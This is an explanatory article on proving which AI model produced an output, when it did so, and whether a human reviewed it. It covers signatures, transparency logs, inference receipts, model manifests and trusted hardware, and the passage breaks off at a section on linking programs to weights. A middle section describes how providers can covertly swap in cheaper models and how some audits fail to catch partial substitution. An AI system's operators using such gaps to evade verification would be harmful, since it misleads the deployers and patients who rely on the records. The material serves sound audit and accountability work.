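# Cryptographic attestation of AI decisions: proving human review, model version and time of output

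## What certificates and signatures prove

Cryptographic attestation of AI decisions means making signed records that let an outsider check afterwards how an AI-assisted decision was made. Most of the tools are old, and browsers already use them to recognise websites, as operating systems do to recognise software updates. More recently, organisations have wanted to use them to prove that a particular version of a model produced a particular output at a particular time, and that a person examined the output before it took effect.

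Suppose a patient asks a health insurer to pay for surgery. The insurer sends the patient's file to an AI model, which recommends refusing the claim. A doctor on the insurer's staff signs off, and the insurer sends a refusal letter. Eighteen months later, the patient disputes the refusal. To defend it, the insurer must provide evidence that the model version it names ran on this file, that it ran at the stated time, and that the doctor reviewed the output.

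The company that runs the model is the provider. The insurer, which uses the output in its decisions, is the deployer, and the doctor is the reviewer. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to believe the evidence, in this case the patient and later perhaps a regulator or a court.

The insurer almost certainly has a database row with a model name, a time and the doctor's user ID. But it runs the database, has a stake in the dispute, and has had eighteen months to edit the row. The patient cannot tell whether an administrator rewrote it last week. Cryptography can solve part of this problem.

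### From a hash to a chain of certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces them. If the insurer had printed the hash of the complete case record on the refusal letter, the patient could later demand the record, hash it and compare the two hashes, which would differ if even one comma had been altered. But a hash doesn't show who computed it, and if the insurer keeps both the record and the hash to itself, it can alter the record and compute a new hash.

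Digital signatures identify a record's author. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced them in 1976, according to CircleID's *From Verification to Trust*. The signer generates two mathematically linked keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share. To sign a record, the signer's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. To check the signature, the relying party hashes the record again and tests the new hash and the signature with the public key. The test passes only if the matching private key signed exactly this data.

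A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed the record and that the record hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove when the record was signed. An insurer could write a record today, date it last year and sign it, and the signature would still be valid. Dated evidence therefore also needs a timestamp token, which is an independent authority's signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time.

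The patient also has to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or machine, and the company that signs it is called a certificate authority. Checking the authority's signature requires its public key, so the patient needs to know whose key that is too. Zeltser (2026), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, describes how the web solves this problem. Browsers and operating systems ship with a list of root authorities. A root authority signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which signs one for the website or company at the end of the chain. The checker works back from the end certificate, testing each signature with the key in the certificate above, until it reaches a key on its list. The checker accepts this key, called a trust root, without further proof, and trust in the other keys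 depends on it.

A certificate may have to be revoked before it expires, for example because a doctor leaves the company or a thief copies a key. The authority revokes it either by adding it to a published list or by answering "revoked" when a checker asks about it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change that certificate issuers and browser makers adopted with no votes against, lists several problems with revocation: queries time out, slow pages down and raise privacy concerns, and authorities do not always revoke bad certificates promptly. The Forum also points out that a certificate describes the facts on the day it was issued, so it becomes less reliable as time passes.

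Its remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. According to the schedule Helme sets out, website certificates issued since March 15, 2026 can last at most 200 days, and the cap falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. These caps don't apply to the certificates people use to sign documents, but the insurer has a similar problem. Eighteen months on, the certificate behind a signature may well have expired, or the authority may have revoked it for reasons that arose later. The patient's lawyer then has to establish whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing, which is possible only with trustworthy evidence of that day.

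Code signing applies the same method to software. A developer builds a program, hashes the file, signs the hash and ships the signature and certificate with the program. Before installing it, the customer's computer recomputes the hash, checks the signature and follows the certificate chain to a trust root. If someone swapped the file in transit, the check fails. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are also stored in files, so a developer can sign them the same way.

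### DigiNotar and the public log

Zeltser notes that the original web design assumed that authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently, that checkers would honour revocations, and that the list of roots would stay stable. There was no public record of the certificates any authority had issued. In 2011 an intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, showed how much the web's security depended on those assumptions.

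*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports on an investigation of the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder entered the company's outer network on June 17, reached the segment with the certificate servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed one for google.com, which someone used for weeks to pose as Google and intercept traffic until the certificate surfaced publicly on August 28. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. They identified 531 false certificates and stressed that the list was incomplete.

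It was incomplete because DigiNotar's software for recording certificate issuance ran on eight servers, all of which the intruder controlled. Investigators found that records had been deleted and manipulated. A suspicious entry could still hint at misuse, but the absence of one did not rule it out. The insurer's database has much the same weakness, except that the insurer itself is best placed to edit it.

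The intruder could use DigiNotar's private keys without copying them. The keys were kept in a dedicated hardware device, and once staff had activated a key with a smartcard, anyone who controlled the servers could use it. DigiNotar had almost no records of who had activated which key and when. One of the compromised servers issued "qualified" certificates, which Dutch law treated as equivalent to a handwritten signature. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out further false certificates that looked just like real ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, including those of innocent customers. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that software makers had to remove DigiNotar from their lists of trusted roots and that the attack led to the company's bankruptcy. In a more recent failure, described in Sectigo's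 *Resource Library*, the authority eMudhra lost its trusted status after it was found to have generated keys with one byte of randomness, enough for only 256 possibilities.

Certificate Transparency is the web's system for detecting false certificates. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public append-only logs, whose operators cannot alter or remove entries undetectably. The log returns a signed timestamp as evidence of the submission. The logs let a domain's owner see that someone has issued a certificate for it, but they "do not themselves prevent misissuance", as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. Had DigiNotar's false google.com certificate been logged, Google could have found it in July.

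Even a dishonest issuer has reason to log its certificates, because browsers require it. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome rejects a public certificate unless it has signed timestamps from two different logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and the logs must be run by at least two separate operators. Laurie and colleagues correctly remark that the mechanism could log any kind of data, but no browser would block an AI system's refusal letter for lacking a log entry. Unless a law or contract requires logging, an insurer can log the decisions that reflect well on it and leave out the rest.

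### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, a way of arranging hashes, lets a patient check one entry in a log of millions without downloading the whole log. The log hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, the root hash, which it signs and publishes. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash above that, and so on up to the root.

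An inclusion proof is the short list of hashes that someone needs in order to get from one entry to the root. Laurie and colleagues work through a log of seven entries. Suppose the insurer's record is the fourth. The patient has the record and receives three hashes from the log:

1. The patient hashes the record, joins the result with the hash of the third entry, and hashes the pair. This gives a hash that covers entries three and four.
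2. The patient joins that with the supplied hash for entries one and two, and hashes again. The result covers the first four entries.
3. The patient joins that with the supplied hash for entries five to seven, and hashes once more.

If the outcome equals the published root hash, the record is in the log. If anyone has changed a character of the record, or the log never held it, the two differ, and nobody can invent three hashes that would make them agree. (One detail guards against a trick. The log puts a zero byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a one byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a joined pair as an entry.)

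The proof stays small because each step up the tree doubles the number of entries covered. Twenty doublings give 2^20 = 1,048,576, so a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Many logs now hold more than two billion certificates, according to Feisty Duck, and a proof for two billion needs only 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, uses the root hashes from last year and today to show that today's log contains all of last year's entries, unchanged and in the same order, with new ones only at the end. For a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes. A patient who saved an old root hash can therefore detect whether the log has since dropped or rewritten any earlier entry.

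The mathematics does not stop a dishonest log operator from keeping two trees, each consistent with itself, and showing one to the patient and the other to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues warn of this and conclude that their protocol alone leaves each log a trusted third party. Relying parties can detect the deception by comparing the root hashes they have received. Google also tests the logs that Chrome accepts, and Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy for log operators includes a check that the logs are append-only and consistent.

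The version 2.0 document is a good place to learn how the tree works, but it is an experimental specification and does not describe what runs today. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, one of the main log operators, would shut down its logs in the original format by the end of February 2026 and write only to logs that use a newer design called Static CT.

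### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a malicious file

A signed statement can be false even when every certificate is genuine and every log is run honestly. The best-known example comes from SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages other organisations' computer networks.

By February 2020, intruders had planted a program on SolarWinds' build systems (Krebs on Security, 2021, citing an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike). When SolarWinds built its Orion software, the program swapped in altered source files just before compilation and kept its own lines out of the build logs. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (FireEye, 2020) gives March 24, 2020 as the signing date of the component FireEye analysed. That component contained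 a back door of almost 4,000 lines by Microsoft's count. FireEye disclosed the campaign in December, after finding victims in government, consulting, technology and telecoms on three continents.

The cryptography worked throughout. A customer who checked the update would have correctly concluded that it came from SolarWinds and had not been changed since SolarWinds signed it. But the signature could not show that the file was what SolarWinds meant to build. A transparency log would not have helped much, since it would have recorded the hash of the compromised file. Sectigo, a certificate company, predicts that the biggest breaches of 2027 will follow this pattern, with attackers abusing the authority to sign instead of stealing keys.

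A signature proves that a key holder made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If the insurer signs a record that names a model version, it cannot later deny having made that claim, but the patient still has to trust that the claim is accurate. If the doctor's key signs the words "I reviewed this output", the patient knows only that someone or something used the key. The doctor may have spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds, and a script with access to the key would have produced an equally valid signature.

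Signatures are still worth having because a false statement that is signed and fixed in place by a log entry is evidence against whoever made it, whereas a false statement in a database row can be edited or denied.

### What the certificate companies propose

Certificate companies want to extend this system to AI. DigiCert, one of the largest, has set out the idea most fully, though it sells the products it is arguing for. Its *Trust Without Compromise in AI*, from 2025, asks readers to imagine a world where "every AI decision is backed by cryptographic proof" and calls that world inevitable. The company's press release of April 30, 2026 is more modest and describes "extending proven PKI principles to agents, models, and content" (DigiCert, 2026). PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the industry's name for the system of keys, certificates and authorities described above.

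DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) describes a system in which developers hash and sign their models. A trusted execution environment, which is special hardware, isolates the running model and reports what was loaded. Time-stamping services date AI outputs, and a transparency log records events in the model's life, such as registration and fine-tuning. In the paper's main example, a hospital scanner runs a diagnostic model cleared by the FDA. Before each use, software compares the running model's hash with a signed manifest of the cleared version, and the model will not run if they differ.

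That would be close to what the insurer needs for its first claim. However, the paper gives only an "expected outcome" for the scanner, not a measured one, and DigiCert's own product chief, Trzupek, is more careful. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 slide deck, he would enforce the check when the machine starts and when it releases the model's decryption key, because a scanner that shuts down with a patient inside is a hazard. He also shows the steps of what he calls a real deployment, which wrote an entry to a public log, but the entry covers the deployment and not any single output. He lists gaps that only new standards can close, including the lack of an agreed format for publishing the correct hashes of model weights. Hardware makers already publish such hashes for firmware.

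Available products have lagged behind the vision. In April, only the content-signing part was available, while the tools for models and for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were still in preview. In September, *DigiCert launches AI Trust Manager for agent control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the general release of a product for finding, managing and controlling agents. This is useful to a security department, but it does not provide proof behind every decision.

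None of this material would show the patient whether a doctor read the file, because it mentions people mainly as owners. DigiCert's credential for agents has a field for "accountable human ownership". DigiCert's *AI Model Trust best practices checklist* includes approval records, but these cover the approval of models before use. The 2025 paper lists human oversight as a principle but offers no mechanism to prove that it took place.

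The insurer's three claims therefore differ greatly in how much precedent they have. The claim about the model version has a close precedent in code signing, which companies have long used to tie a named release to an exact file. Code signing does not show that the file ran on a given case, so it is a better precedent for identifying the model than for proving its use. The claim about time has a precedent in the timestamps that already accompany signed documents and software. The claim about review has no precedent, because no certificate, log or signing system in ordinary use was built to show that signers had read and weighed what they signed. Enterprise security can show that an employee's credentials opened a file or approved a payment, and law in many places treats some digital signatures like ink ones, but neither shows that the employee reviewed the contents.

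## Stating the claim and identifying the model

Whoever builds the insurer's evidence must first decide whose lies it should expose, and to whom. A record that exposes one kind of liar may not expose another, and at least four parties could be lying in the dispute over the refusal.

The provider could bill for one model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the right model, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds ways to save money without changing the model, such as dropping the earlier part of a long input, cutting the model's reasoning short, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. All of these deceive the insurer first, and then the patient. The insurer couldn't detect the deception from its own records, because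 the model name in them is whatever the provider's system sent back.

The insurer could lie too. After the complaint arrives, it could run the file through newer models until one writes a persuasive refusal, then backdate the result to last year. This would deceive the patient and the court, and the provider could be a useful witness against it. If the insurer runs the model on its own machines, it is both provider and deployer, so there is no such witness.

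The doctor could have signed without looking at the file. That would deceive the patient and perhaps the insurer, although an insurer that rewards its doctors for clearing files quickly may not want to find out.

Finally, an outsider could forge a record, alter an output on its way to the insurer, or replay an old output as the answer to a new request. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard, lists tampering and replay among its threats. Signatures work well against outsiders, who don't have the keys, but not against the provider, the insurer or the doctor, who do. Song rejects signed receipts for this reason, calling a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That objection is fair when the provider is the suspect, but the insurer can't forge the provider's signature, so a provider's receipt is decent evidence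 against an insurer that rewrites its records, unless the two collude.

The timing of a check also affects what it can prove. The insurer's software can send a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, with its request to the model. If the signed reply contains that nonce, the provider must have signed it after the request was sent. The patient, checking eighteen months later, can't run this test. The insurer can show the nonce it used, but the patient has to trust that the insurer chose it on the day of the request.

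### A receipt, field by field

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a signed record of one request to a model and the model's answer. The document is a draft dated July 5, 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. It may never become a standard. The software that runs the model signs the receipt from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose hardware can sign its own report of what was loaded.

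An AIR receipt has sixteen required fields and two optional ones, and a checker must reject any receipt with extra fields. There is no field for a human reviewer, so the receipt can support the insurer's claims about the model and the time but not its claim about the doctor.

Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields into three classes. A self-asserted field is supported only by the signing software's assertion. Relying parties can check an externally corroborable field against something they already hold, such as the original request. An attestation-corroborable field counts as evidence only after a checker has obtained the hardware's signed report, verified it and matched it to the receipt, and only if the receipt's signing key can be shown to belong to that hardware.

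| Field | What it holds | Class | What the patient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer's name, chosen by the operator | Self-asserted | Compare it with the expected name |
| `iat` | Time the model finished, by the software's clock | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| `cti` | Unique receipt number | Self-asserted | Spot a duplicate |
| `eat_profile` | Fixed label for this receipt format | Self-asserted | Confirm the format |
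| `eat_nonce` (optional) | Number supplied by the requester | Externally corroborable | Nothing, since only its issuer knows it was fresh |
| `model_id`, `model_version` | Name and version, free text | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| `model_hash` | Hash of the model's files | Externally corroborable | Compare it with a trusted reference hash, if one exists |
| `model_hash_scheme` (optional) | Method behind that hash | Self-asserted | Learn how to recompute it |
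| `request_hash`, `response_hash` | Hashes of the input and output | Externally corroborable | Recompute them from the exact bytes |
| `attestation_doc_hash` | Hash of the hardware's report | Attestation-corroborable | Obtain the report, verify it and hash it |
| `enclave_measurements` | Hashes of the software in the TEE | Attestation-corroborable | Match them to the verified report |
| `policy_version`, `sequence_number`, `execution_time_ms`, `memory_peak_mb` | Policy label, running count, duration, memory use | Self-asserted | Nothing |
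| `security_mode` | "production" or "evaluation" | Self-asserted | Reject the receipt if it is "evaluation" |

Twelve of the eighteen fields are self-asserted, including the two the insurer would most like to rely on, the issue time and the version name. The operator types in the version name as free text. The issue time comes from the machine's clock, and a compromised program can replace it with any other time. A receipt with "claims-review 4.2" and a date in March therefore proves only that the signing software put those values there.

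The request and response hashes are more useful, but the patient may be unable to reproduce the request hash even with every page of the medical file. The insurer's software sent the file in a bundle that probably included the policy wording and some instructions, and one different byte in that bundle changes the hash, so the insurer must keep the exact bytes and hand them over. If both hashes match, they show that the signing software recorded the request and response together, but, as Tsyrulnikov points out, they do not prove that the model produced this response from this request.

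These hashes can also reveal the response. If it is only the word "approve" or "refuse", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and see which result matches the hash in the receipt. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but the patient then needs both the response and the secret value to check the hash.

The hardware fields look like the strongest evidence in the receipt, so they are easy to overrate. The software itself copies the measurements into the receipt, so they are no better evidence than the version name until someone compares them with the hardware's report. The hardware usually produces that report when the program starts, which may be weeks before the patient's file arrives. A successful check shows that a key tied to the approved program signed the receipt, but not that the program handled this file at the stated time.

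Tsyrulnikov concludes that a later auditor can get neither a trustworthy time nor a complete set of receipts from AIR alone, and suggests adding an outside service such as a transparency log. Completeness matters to the patient because without it the insurer could run the file five times, get a recommendation to pay in four runs, and produce only the receipt from the fifth. That receipt would pass every check.

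### What a version name leaves out

The model hash is the only field in the receipt that could identify the version, and it helps only if the patient has a reference hash to compare it with. Producing that reference requires someone to have defined beforehand what "version 4.2" consists of.

Weights alone don't identify a model, because its behavior can also depend on its chat template, a small text file that sets out how to lay out a conversation before the model reads it. Kimi K2 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. A developer who tried to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a popular program for running such models, found that Kimi K2's ability to call external tools depended on its chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells readers to use copies of the model with templates newer than a particular update.

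Hidden instructions matter at least as much. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified hidden prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

A model manifest is a signed list of hashes covering the weights and everything else that fixes how a model behaves. For the insurer's system, a short one might look like this (the names and hashes are invented):

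```
name             claims-review 4.2
weights          12 files                     sha256 7c1e...
number format    8-bit, with scale factors    sha256 e240...
tokenizer        and chat template            sha256 b09a...
hidden prompt    text plus random value       sha256 51fd...
adapter          surgery-claims               sha256 c3a8...
sampling         temperature 0, limit 2,000 tokens
software         inference engine build       sha256 08b6...
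retrieval data   policy wording, 2 March      sha256 9d77...
filters          input and output checks      sha256 f412...
signatures       provider; insurer
```

The number format sets the precision at which the machine stores and multiplies the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model. Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks the next word and when it stops. Retrieval data are documents that the software looks up and adds to the request, in this case the patient's policy terms. Filters are separate programs that block or change the model's input or output.

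The upper part of this list is similar to Song's list of what a provider should commit to, which covers the stored weights, number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompt and sampling rule. Song's list leaves out external filters that are themselves models, which would need their own commitments. The retrieval data are usually the insurer's, and the provider may never see them as a separate item. The example therefore has two signatures, because a provider that signed the whole list would be vouching for documents it can't check.

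A complete manifest also changes often. If the insurer updates its policy wording weekly, the manifest and its hash change each time, even though the model is the same. A regulator who approves "version 4.2" therefore has to decide which lines of the manifest may change without new approval. Otherwise the insurer will either seek approval constantly or, more likely, leave out the lines that change often.

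One of AIR's three hashing methods sets the model hash to the hash of a manifest that covers, for example, the weights, tokenizer and configuration files. Tsyrulnikov leaves sampling settings and a separate hash of the hidden prompt to a possible future version, and warns that the sampling settings would still be self-reported by the software. A checker generally couldn't confirm them by rerunning the request, because AI chips in production don't give bit-for-bit identical results each time.

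### Signing the files

The Model Signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) already defines a format for signing the files in the manifest. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), developers can sign with their own long-lived key or use a "keyless" method, in which they log in with an existing account and receive a certificate that lasts only minutes.

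Some large developers sign models this way, including the chip maker NVIDIA for those in its NGC catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery* also reports that checking these signatures on the way into a serving system is still manual. If an operator forgets to check, the model still works and no warning appears, whereas a browser would refuse a bad certificate.

Identifying a large model is difficult partly because its files can now exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing models of this size on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage of production, and proposes using the graphics chips that run the model instead. Sharif proposes hashing each layer separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use. Every change to the files requires new hashes and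 a new signature.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A developer may sign the full-precision weights, but people who run a model on their own machines often download a 4-bit copy that somebody else made. Quantization changes the bytes of the weights, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to the copy. The maker of the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this proves only who made the copy.

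Sharif proposes a record that ties the copy to its parent. It contains hashes of the copy, the parent and the conversion program. It also gives the size of the rounding error in each layer, so that a checker can reject a copy with suspiciously large errors. Liu and Tsai doubt that error limits are enough. They made a targeted edit to a model, and the statistical tests they had designed to catch tampering did not detect it. They prefer to repeat the conversion and compare the results byte for byte, which works only if the checker knows everything that went into the conversion.

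Almost nobody publishes that much information. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that used GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None of the 198 with usable files recorded all the inputs that Liu and Tsai's procedure required. GGUF has no field for the build environment, and only 19 of the accompanying descriptions identified the release of the conversion program.

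Little information is missing, however. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the main 4-bit file and an 8-bit file from the published details. None of the 4-bit files matched the published ones. When they added the exact format of each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard Intel-type processor. The eighth came from an older release whose build environment they couldn't reproduce.

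Some conversions use calibration statistics, which record which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, and these have to come from whoever made the copy. Liu and Tsai recomputed them for one model from the same text, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. The differences were tiny, but using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished model. A manifest for a compressed copy should therefore contain a hash of the actual calibration file, along with the parent's hash, the recipe and the build settings. Even then, a perfect match shows only that the conversion was faithful, and a faithful copy of a malicious parent is also malicious.

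### Committing to weights that stay secret

A commercial provider won't give the patient its weights to hash, but it can publish a commitment, a value that fixes hidden data so that the provider can't change it later. In the simplest form, the provider writes the manifest, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. In a dispute, the provider shows the manifest and the random number to an expert under a confidentiality order, and the expert recomputes the hash. Without the random number, some of the contents, such as a sampling setting or a short hidden prompt, might be easy to guess.

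Song's more elaborate version, `model_id`, commits the provider to the deployed weights and settings in a form that later lets it prove facts about a particular response without revealing those weights and settings. The provider must publish whichever version it uses before the events in dispute, with a date that someone else can vouch for.

With a commitment, the patient's lawyer could show that the insurer named the same configuration for the refusal as for a hundred approvals. The commitment wouldn't show whether that configuration is any good, which takes testing, or whether it ran, since a provider can commit to its best model and answer the request with a cheaper one.

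### How often the served model differs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for this that uses only a model's text output. The auditor sends the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because models answer with some randomness. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches. Let A be the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one of each. The test statistic is

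A + B − 2C

If both sets of answers come from the same model, A, B and C should be about equal and the result close to zero. If the service runs a different model, its answers resemble each other more than they resemble the trusted copy's, and the result rises. The auditor also calculates how large a result chance alone would produce.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked versions of a model, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about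 as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but according to the paper, the company didn't see the work before its release.

A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because honest companies also choose different sampling settings and add hidden prompts, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and also simulated cheats that answer only a tenth of requests with another model. *API-TAIL* adjusted the method of Gao and colleagues to tolerate honest variation, and the adjusted method caught none of these cheats with 200 requests.

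*API-TAIL*'s own method runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer. It corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so only the provider can use it on a model whose weights are secret.

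The worst results come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and they tested 24 endpoints at three of them. They identified the model behind each endpoint by its answers to a fixed set of questions. In a small controlled trial, this method wrongly flagged endpoints running the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of swaps. Eleven of the 24 endpoints appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. Two that sold GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

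Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of medical exam questions. It scored 83.82 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through all three resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. They couldn't establish the cause of the gap, but a check of the model's identity alone would have passed a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

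An insurer that buys directly from an established provider runs less risk of this kind, but the model may still change while the insurer is using it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so they flagged a change only when the daily average shifted from the previous day's by an unusual amount for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

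When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It costs only about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them and tests it on 131 endpoints.

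These tests wouldn't directly help the patient, because they measure how a service behaves now over many requests and can't show which model wrote one letter eighteen months ago. An insurer that had run them continuously, and published or timestamped the results as they came in, would have some evidence about the week the letter was written.

Developers have begun to test the companies that serve their models. Moonshot launched the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after seeing what it called "significant differences" in how well other companies' copies of Kimi K2 called tools. Its tests of November 15, 2025 scored each vendor on how closely its decisions to call a tool matched those of the official service, and on how often the calls followed the required format. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi K2, so it is grading its competitors, but it publishes the tool for others to run. Kimi's *Rebuilding the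 "Chain of Trust"* describes a successor that adds a mathematics test with long answers, because short tests can miss damage from quantization. The successor also gives vendors early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

A provider may not know that its own service has gone wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described bugs that had degraded its Claude models since August. On August 5, its systems began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish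 their reports from the usual complaints, and its own evaluations didn't detect the problem. It corrected the routing on September 4.

Another of the bugs was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. This bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. A hash of the weight files would not have revealed it, because the fault was in the code that chooses each word after the model has used its weights to calculate the probabilities. If each answer had carried a signed receipt with the hash of the exact software build, Anthropic could at least have worked out afterwards which answers came from the faulty build.

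## Showing which model ran with trusted hardware

A manifest defines "claims-review 4.2", but it doesn't show that version 4.2 processed the patient's file. The provider's software could record which model it used, but a dishonest provider could change the software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes such a change detectable, because the processor signs a record of what it loaded into the TEE. The TEE also isolates the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. The patient then has to trust the provider less and the chip's manufacturer more.

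### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check that record from a distance. The insurer's software might do so before it sends the patient's file:

1. The chip holds a private key, and the chip maker has certified the matching public key. Intel, for example, runs an online service that supplies the certificate for a particular machine.
2. When the provider starts its program in the TEE, the hardware hashes the program and its initial configuration. The result is the program's measurement.
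3. The insurer's software sends a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it.
4. The insurer's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches a reference value published for the approved program, and that the nonce is the one it sent.

If these checks succeed, the insurer has evidence that a genuine TEE launched the approved software, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* says attestation also shows whether the machine's security components are up to date, which matters because chip makers keep finding and fixing flaws in them.

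The attestation described so far covers only the launch. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that attestation certifies which software is installed but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. The paper describes a stricter method called proof of execution, in which the trusted part of the chip monitors one chosen function and signs evidence only if the function ran to the end on a given input and produced a given output. The paper applies this method to small, cheap devices. On a server with a large model, the measured program usually has to record its own inputs and outputs, which is the purpose of a receipt.

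The IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture gives the parties standard names. The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself, here the provider's program in its TEE. The endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result, and the relying party decides how to act on it.

In the live check above, the insurer is both verifier and relying party. In the dispute, the patient is the relying party and will need someone else, perhaps a court's expert, to act as verifier. The expert also needs reference values, which the provider supplies for its own serving software. If the provider publishes only the hash of a closed program, a match shows that this program started, but not what it does. To learn what it does, the expert would have to read the source code, build the program from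 it and confirm that the measurement matches.

Even then, the report identifies a program, while the insurer's claim is about a model. To connect the two, the expert must establish that the program loaded the right weights, that the key on the receipt belongs to this program, and that the graphics chip doing the arithmetic was also protected.

### From the program to the weights

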